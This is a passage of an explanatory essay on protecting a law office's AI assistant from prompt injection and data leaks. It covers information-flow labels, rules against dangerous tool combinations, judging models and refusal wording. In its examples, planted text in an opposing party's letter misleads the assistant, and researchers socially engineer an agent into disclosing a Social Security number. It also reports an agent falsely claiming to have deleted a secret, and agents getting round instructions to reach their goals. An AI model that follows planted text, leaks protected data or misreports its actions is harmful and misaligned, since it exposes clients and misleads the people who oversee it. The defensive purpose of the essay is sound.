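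All of this assumes that the tags are right when the data enters the system. Narisetty and colleagues point out that most defences of this type trust whatever the user types. If the lawyer pastes the opposing party's letter into her message, the planning model reads the planted paragraph as part of her request. They also report that FIDES, a similar system, trusts data that someone forgot to label. The office should instead treat unlabelled documents as untrusted and private by default. As with an allowlist, the lawyer will then notice most missing labels because something she needs stops working.

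Somebody also has to write the policies. Tallam and Miller expect companies with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. The law office has only three tools, but it would still have to decide who may read each document, including whether the barrister may see all of D-101. It could take many of these answers from the archive's existing permissions.

### Rules against dangerous combinations

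An office that can't rebuild its assistant around CaMeL could use a much simpler rule. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent all three of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison covered in November 2025 in his series *Prompt injection*, turns a similar warning into a design rule: an agent may have at most two of three properties. The third property is broader than Willison's because it covers changes the agent can make as well as external communication.

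The law office's assistant has all three, in D-101, D-102 and send_email. The office could remove any one of them. It could keep D-101 out of sessions that read the other side's letters, keep those letters out of sessions that use D-101, or let the assistant send email only to the lawyer. Or it could leave all three available at the start and have the harness record what the session has already read:

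```
if call.sends_outside and session.read_private and session.read_untrusted:
    refuse
```

This needs only two labels per document and no planning model. Most of the effort goes into deciding which calls count as outside communication. Cowork's users had private files, a document from a stranger and a network connection that reached only permitted hosts. Someone who regarded Anthropic's domain, one of those hosts, as internal would have counted only the first two properties, and the files would still have been sent out. Web searches, page fetches and files that another program later forwards also send information out.

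The rule is also less precise than CaMeL. In the barrister example, CaMeL allows the comparison to go to the right person, while the session rule blocks it because the assistant has read both documents. The session rule would also block the harmless meeting confirmation. The lawyer could send the confirmation from a fresh session, as long as that session doesn't inherit notes or memories from the first. Otherwise the assistant could read D-101 on Monday, read D-102 on Tuesday, and combine them without either session having all three properties.

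The lethal trifecta covers only data theft. An assistant that can't send anything outside the office could still follow a planted instruction to delete the matter's files. Meta's rule covers this too, so an office that adopts it should have the harness refuse calls that delete files, change files or send something out once a session has read both kinds of document.

### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

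In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu argue that designers should expect some attacks to succeed and should limit the damage. They say the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks fraudsters use on people. One email from 2025 was written as a routine follow-up on a company restructuring and claimed that the assistant had full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles. It worked half the time in a test with one particular user request. To catch such an email, a filter would have to detect a lie, often without the necessary context.

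OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer trains the worker, expects some customers to lie, and has its computer system cap the refunds. For ChatGPT, OpenAI looks for paths from a *source*, through which an attacker can influence the agent, to a *sink*, an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The harness then puts a safeguard at the sink. One such safeguard is Safe Url, a check on web addresses that either blocks a transmission or asks the user to confirm it.

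This argument fits well with CaMeL and the rules against combinations, which are also designed on the assumption that a model may be deceived. The comparison with refunds is limited, though, because a company can cap its losses at £50 a customer, while the client's minimum settlement stops being secret the first time it reaches the opposing party. For D-101, the office needs to block that first transmission, and a confirmation prompt is a weak way to do so when the lawyer has already approved thirty others that morning. A fixed rule that text derived from D-101 may go only to the lawyer, the barrister and the client would work better. The lawyer could still send the figure to someone else herself, from her own email account.

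## Which limits can only be put in words?

Code can enforce the rule for D-101 because the rule names one document and three recipients. Other rules contain nothing that code can compare. Suppose another team at the firm is helping the client secretly negotiate a merger, and the partners decide that the assistant working on this dispute should read nothing about it. The archive has no field that marks documents about the merger. A search for "merger" would miss a memo that uses only the code name "Falcon", and would catch a letter about a 1998 merger. D-107, the payment schedule, contains a clause that makes the whole sum payable if the client's ownership changes, and two careful lawyers could disagree about whether that concerns the merger.

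The office can label documents beforehand so that code can compare the labels. Alternatively, it can have a second model judge each request, or instruct the model that reads and writes for the lawyer.

| Method | Who can err | Can planted text reach the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Whoever attaches the labels, and the programmer who writes the comparison | Not the comparison, but it can reach the label if a model assigns it after reading the document |
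| Judging model | The judging model, and whoever words its rule | Yes, if it reads the document or the working model's reasons |
| Instruction | The working model, and whoever words the instruction | Yes, because the model reads the instruction and the documents as one sequence |

An instruction that limits documents by subject is also hard to follow, because the working model usually finds out what a document is about by reading it, and by then it has broken the rule. It can obey only when a title or a search excerpt reveals the subject beforehand.

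### How code compares labels

A label can be a set of topics:

```
label(D-102) = {}
label(D-107) = {merger}
closed       = {merger}

open a document only if its label and "closed" share no topic
```

If the office bars the assistant from opening the labelled documents, this check is enough. If the assistant may read a document but not pass on its contents, the label has to stay attached to the text, as CaMeL's tags do. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), data derived from two sources carries the join of their labels. When the labels are sets of topics, the join is their union. The harness allows a tool call only if the labels on the call and its arguments stay within the level the tool's policy permits.

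In *SPA*, the planning model's whole context also has a label that combines the labels of everything the model has seen. One memo about the merger would therefore mark the rest of the session, just as D-101 would. Christodorescu and colleagues call this problem "label explosion". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much an output reveals about each input. That would permit more work, but an estimate can be too low, whereas a combined label always includes every input.

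The office also needs a way to make exceptions, for example when the client agrees that the barrister should know about the merger. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), the owner's consent changes the destination's label for the records concerned. The barrister could then receive the merger files, while everyone else would still be excluded. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that a policy must authorise any exception and that the harness must still enforce it at run time. If a letter claims that the merger is now public, the files therefore stay closed until someone at the office changes the record.

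### Wrong labels and missing checks

A paralegal who labels the archive may miss the Falcon memo. Programs can infer some labels instead. FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), takes an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients. If someone has shared the email more widely, this label is too strict, which is fairly harmless because it leads to needless refusals. The paper also considers upgrading a document from untrusted to trusted after a classifier has checked it for planted instructions, but warns that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. The comparison of labels would still be exact, but an attacker who fooled the classifier would have changed one of the labels being compared.

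The office could let a model add the merger label but require a person to remove it. Planted text could still lead the model to leave the label off a new document, so any document without a label should stay closed until a person has looked at it, even if that delays an urgent letter.

Correct labels also fail wherever the code doesn't check them. In January 2026, customers reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant for office work, was processing emails labeled confidential despite a policy that should have excluded them. Nobody had attacked the system. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft blamed a code error affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Inboxes were unaffected, but the threads in those two folders presumably included incoming emails too, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft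 admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. Microsoft has since deployed a fix.

*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) argues that data systems should enforce such policies so that each agent's developers don't have to. Its early prototype rewrites database queries to apply the policy. A check in the mail store might have covered all of Copilot's folders, although a bug there would affect every program that reads mail.

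Benchmarks give little evidence about how often people or programs choose the wrong label. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* points out that AgentDojo doesn't include correct labels to compare with. AgentDojo's attacks may also be too weak to show what labels add. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), all the models tested resisted all 105 attacks even with label enforcement switched off, both in CaMeL and in the paper's own agent.

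### A second model as judge

When the working model requests D-107, the harness can send the rule and some information about the document to a judging model and act on its answer. Rao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FragFuse*, explain that developers often use a language model, or even another agent, for access control because policies are broad and requests are complex. The working model's own training isn't enough, because a request can look harmless and still break the application's rules. An order for wine, for example, looks harmless but is prohibited if the customer is under 21 and the shop is in the United States. In their tests, attackers with only an ordinary user's access got prohibited requests past such checks 86.3% of the time on average. These attackers were the agents' own users, so the rate doesn't measure what a letter from outside could do.

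The judging model's input affects both what it can detect and what can mislead it. If it sees only a file number and a title chosen by the office, text inside the document can't influence it, but it also can't find the clause in D-107. If it reads the document, it can consider the clause, but a planted sentence claiming that nothing in the document concerns a merger could mislead it. If it relies on the working model's reasons for requesting the document, planted text that has misled the working model can influence it indirectly.

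The office can limit the harm from these errors by giving the judging model no tools, accepting only "allow" or "refuse" as an answer, and consulting it only after the allowlist has approved the document. A wrong answer then can't give access to a document outside the allowlist.

Even a fairly accurate judge makes many mistakes over a large archive. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment with testers. Recognising the subject of a memo is a different task, so the following figures only illustrate the arithmetic:

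```
1,000 documents on the list, 20 of them about the merger
The judge catches 89% of the 20 and wrongly refuses 2% of the other 980

merger documents refused:        0.89 × 20  ≈ 18
merger documents let through:    0.11 × 20  ≈ 2
other documents refused:         0.02 × 980 ≈ 20

P(at least one let through) = 1 − 0.89^20 ≈ 0.90
```

More than half the refusals would be mistakes. If the assistant requested every document and the judge's errors were independent, at least one merger document would get through nine times out of ten. The office would do better to run the judging model over the archive once, before any session, and have a paralegal check the 38 refusals and a sample of the rest. It can then use the checked answers as labels.

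### A refused number in a disclosed email

If the working model makes the decision, it has to recognise what a request would reveal. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model failed to. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to find faults in agents that had email accounts, file access and persistent memory. One agent, Jarvis, managed the mailbox of an invented owner called Danny. The researchers had placed an email there containing his Social Security number (a US identity number useful to fraudsters), bank account number and medical details.

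Jarvis refused when someone other than Danny asked for the Social Security number in the email, but when asked for the full email, it disclosed everything, including the number. The researcher had presented himself as a colleague with a deadline, asked for a list of recent emails, and then requested their contents. He also asked Jarvis to check that the list was complete, and it returned 18 conversations, up from six. One of the added conversations contained another person's secret.

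Nobody had marked these details as secret, so the case doesn't show a model breaking an explicit instruction. Shapira and colleagues looked for single examples of serious faults and didn't estimate how often they occur. But the same fault could easily lead a model to break a written rule such as "never reveal a Social Security number", because a request for an email doesn't mention the number the email contains.

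Guarding a document is much easier than guarding a fact, because a document has an identifier that code can check, while a fact can turn up anywhere. A check that stopped the researcher from opening Danny's email would have protected every fact in it, including those nobody had thought to list. Code can search for nine digits in the usual pattern of a Social Security number, but the lowest settlement the client would accept could appear as "£200,000", "two hundred thousand" or "a fifth of the claim". A reader could also infer a good deal about it from a note that the client rejected £190,000 and hesitated over £205,000.

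The office can therefore protect a fact most reliably by keeping it in few documents and restricting access to those. An assistant that drafts letters to the other side doesn't need D-101. Blocking D-101 also withholds its harmless parts, unless the office splits the file.

### What an instruction adds to a limit in code

An instruction is still useful when code enforces the limit. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* explains that planning models given the labels and policies are better at finding plans that don't violate them. If the system prompt lists D-101, D-102 and D-107, the model can plan to use only those three files instead of discovering the limit through repeated refusals.

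The instruction can also tell the model to report what it couldn't read. A summary of D-102 is much more useful if it ends with "The letter relies on a guarantee, D-088, which I could not open." Without that sentence, the lawyer may assume the assistant has checked the guarantee, or the model may guess its terms. But the model's report isn't always reliable. In one case from Shapira and colleagues, an agent claimed to have deleted a secret that was still in the owner's mailbox. The harness should therefore add the refused requests from its log to the summary, whatever the model has written.

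Finally, the instruction can include how the model should ask for permission. A tool called request_access could send the lawyer the file number and a reason for the request. The lawyer's approval would still need the safeguards against careless clicking.

The prompt should name only what the assistant may read. "Read nothing about the merger with Falcon" would reveal that there is a merger, both to the model and to anyone who can get it to repeat its instructions. Similarly, the agent that claimed to have deleted the secret kept the password confidential, as it had promised, but revealed that the secret existed.

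### Wording the refusal

A refusal message goes to the model, which may repeat it to someone else or follow it badly. For the law office, it could read:

```
This document is not available in this session.
Do not look for another route to it.
Continue with the available documents and tell the user
which reference you could not follow.
If the task needs it, call request_access.
```

Like the office's original message, this one doesn't reveal whether the document exists. A model that writes its own refusal can reveal much more, which fixed wording from the harness avoids. In *Agents of Chaos*, one agent became suspicious and refused to arrange a meeting with its owner, but revealed his private email address in the process.

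A uniform message makes mistakes harder to correct. If the model requests "D-1O7", with a letter O in place of the zero, it can't determine from the message whether it mistyped the number or the file is off limits. The harness can safely reply that the file number is invalid, because the format of the numbers doesn't reveal which files exist.

If the harness silently removes closed documents from search results, the model may write "the archive contains nothing on this subject", which could be false. The system prompt can include an instruction to write "I found nothing in the documents available to me" instead.

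The second line of the refusal is only an instruction, and the Medicare case showed that a refusal may do little to stop an agent pursuing a task. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports on security guidance led by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a training organisation. They recommend circuit breakers, which automatically suspend an agent when it crosses a threshold, because an agent won't stop to reconsider after a warning as a person would. The law office could end a session after, say, five refused requests. If the threshold is too low, a letter with many cross-references would trigger it.

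### How to divide the work between prompt and code

Rittenhouse and Johnson argue that no access rule should depend on the prompt. "The model is never the control," they write. They would limit each search to the user's permissions before any text reaches the model, and refuse tool calls by default. This works for files with owners and permissions, but somebody still has to translate a limit based on topic, such as "about the merger", into permissions before code can apply it.

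Government agencies recommend a wider mix of measures. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with the National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, published in Australia as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The agencies recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules, deny lists, constraints that agents can't override, and a second agent to check new tasks against policy. They don't specify which kinds of rule belong with which measure. But they warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives, so an office that wrote only "do-not-do" rules would ignore much of the guidance. They also recommend a central decision point to check that each request is authorised, and say agents should stop and consult a person when a situation is uncertain.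 The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

They warn, imprecisely, that agents may gain too much access where allow lists are "incomplete or outdated". An outdated allowlist can give too much access, for example if it still includes a file from a matter that the lawyer has left. Being incomplete wouldn't have this effect, since missing entries make only a denylist more permissive.

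The agencies' most demanding advice is to use such agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A law office that followed it literally would keep D-101 away from the assistant, and so would not need to control what the assistant does with the figure. Many offices will want more help than that and will be accepting a risk the agencies advise against.

Later in May, the NSA published separate guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), on the protocol for connecting agents to tools. It recommends grouping tools and models by the classification of the data they handle, and denying access paths that a server doesn't need. The law office could keep the merger files in a separate archive with its own assistant. Code could then enforce the rule about the merger, provided that people file the documents in the right archive.

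Clear wording still matters alongside such boundaries. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries can increase the risk of agents acting unexpectedly.

Few rules about access have to remain in words once somebody has done the labelling. A judging model is most useful for new text that has no label yet, especially if its author has no reason to deceive the judge. An instruction is enough when breaking it would expose nothing. On that basis, the law office could sort six of its rules like this:

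| Rule | Where to put it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open only files of this matter | Code | The archive already records each file's matter, so the harness can compare identifiers. |
| Send email only to people on the matter's contact list | Code | The harness can compare addresses exactly. |
| Read nothing about the merger | Labels | A file number doesn't reveal the subject, but a person can decide it before the session. Unlabelled files stay closed. |
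| Send text drawn from D-101 only to the lawyer, the barrister and the client | Labels | The assistant has to read D-101, so the restriction must follow the text into summaries and emails. |
| Hold back letters that the other side seems to have sent by mistake | Judging model | New letters have no labels, and the sender has no motive to disguise the mistake. The lawyer can release a letter held back in error. |
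| Say which documents you could not open | Instruction | The rule concerns what the model writes. Breaking it opens no document, and the harness can add the missing list from its log. |
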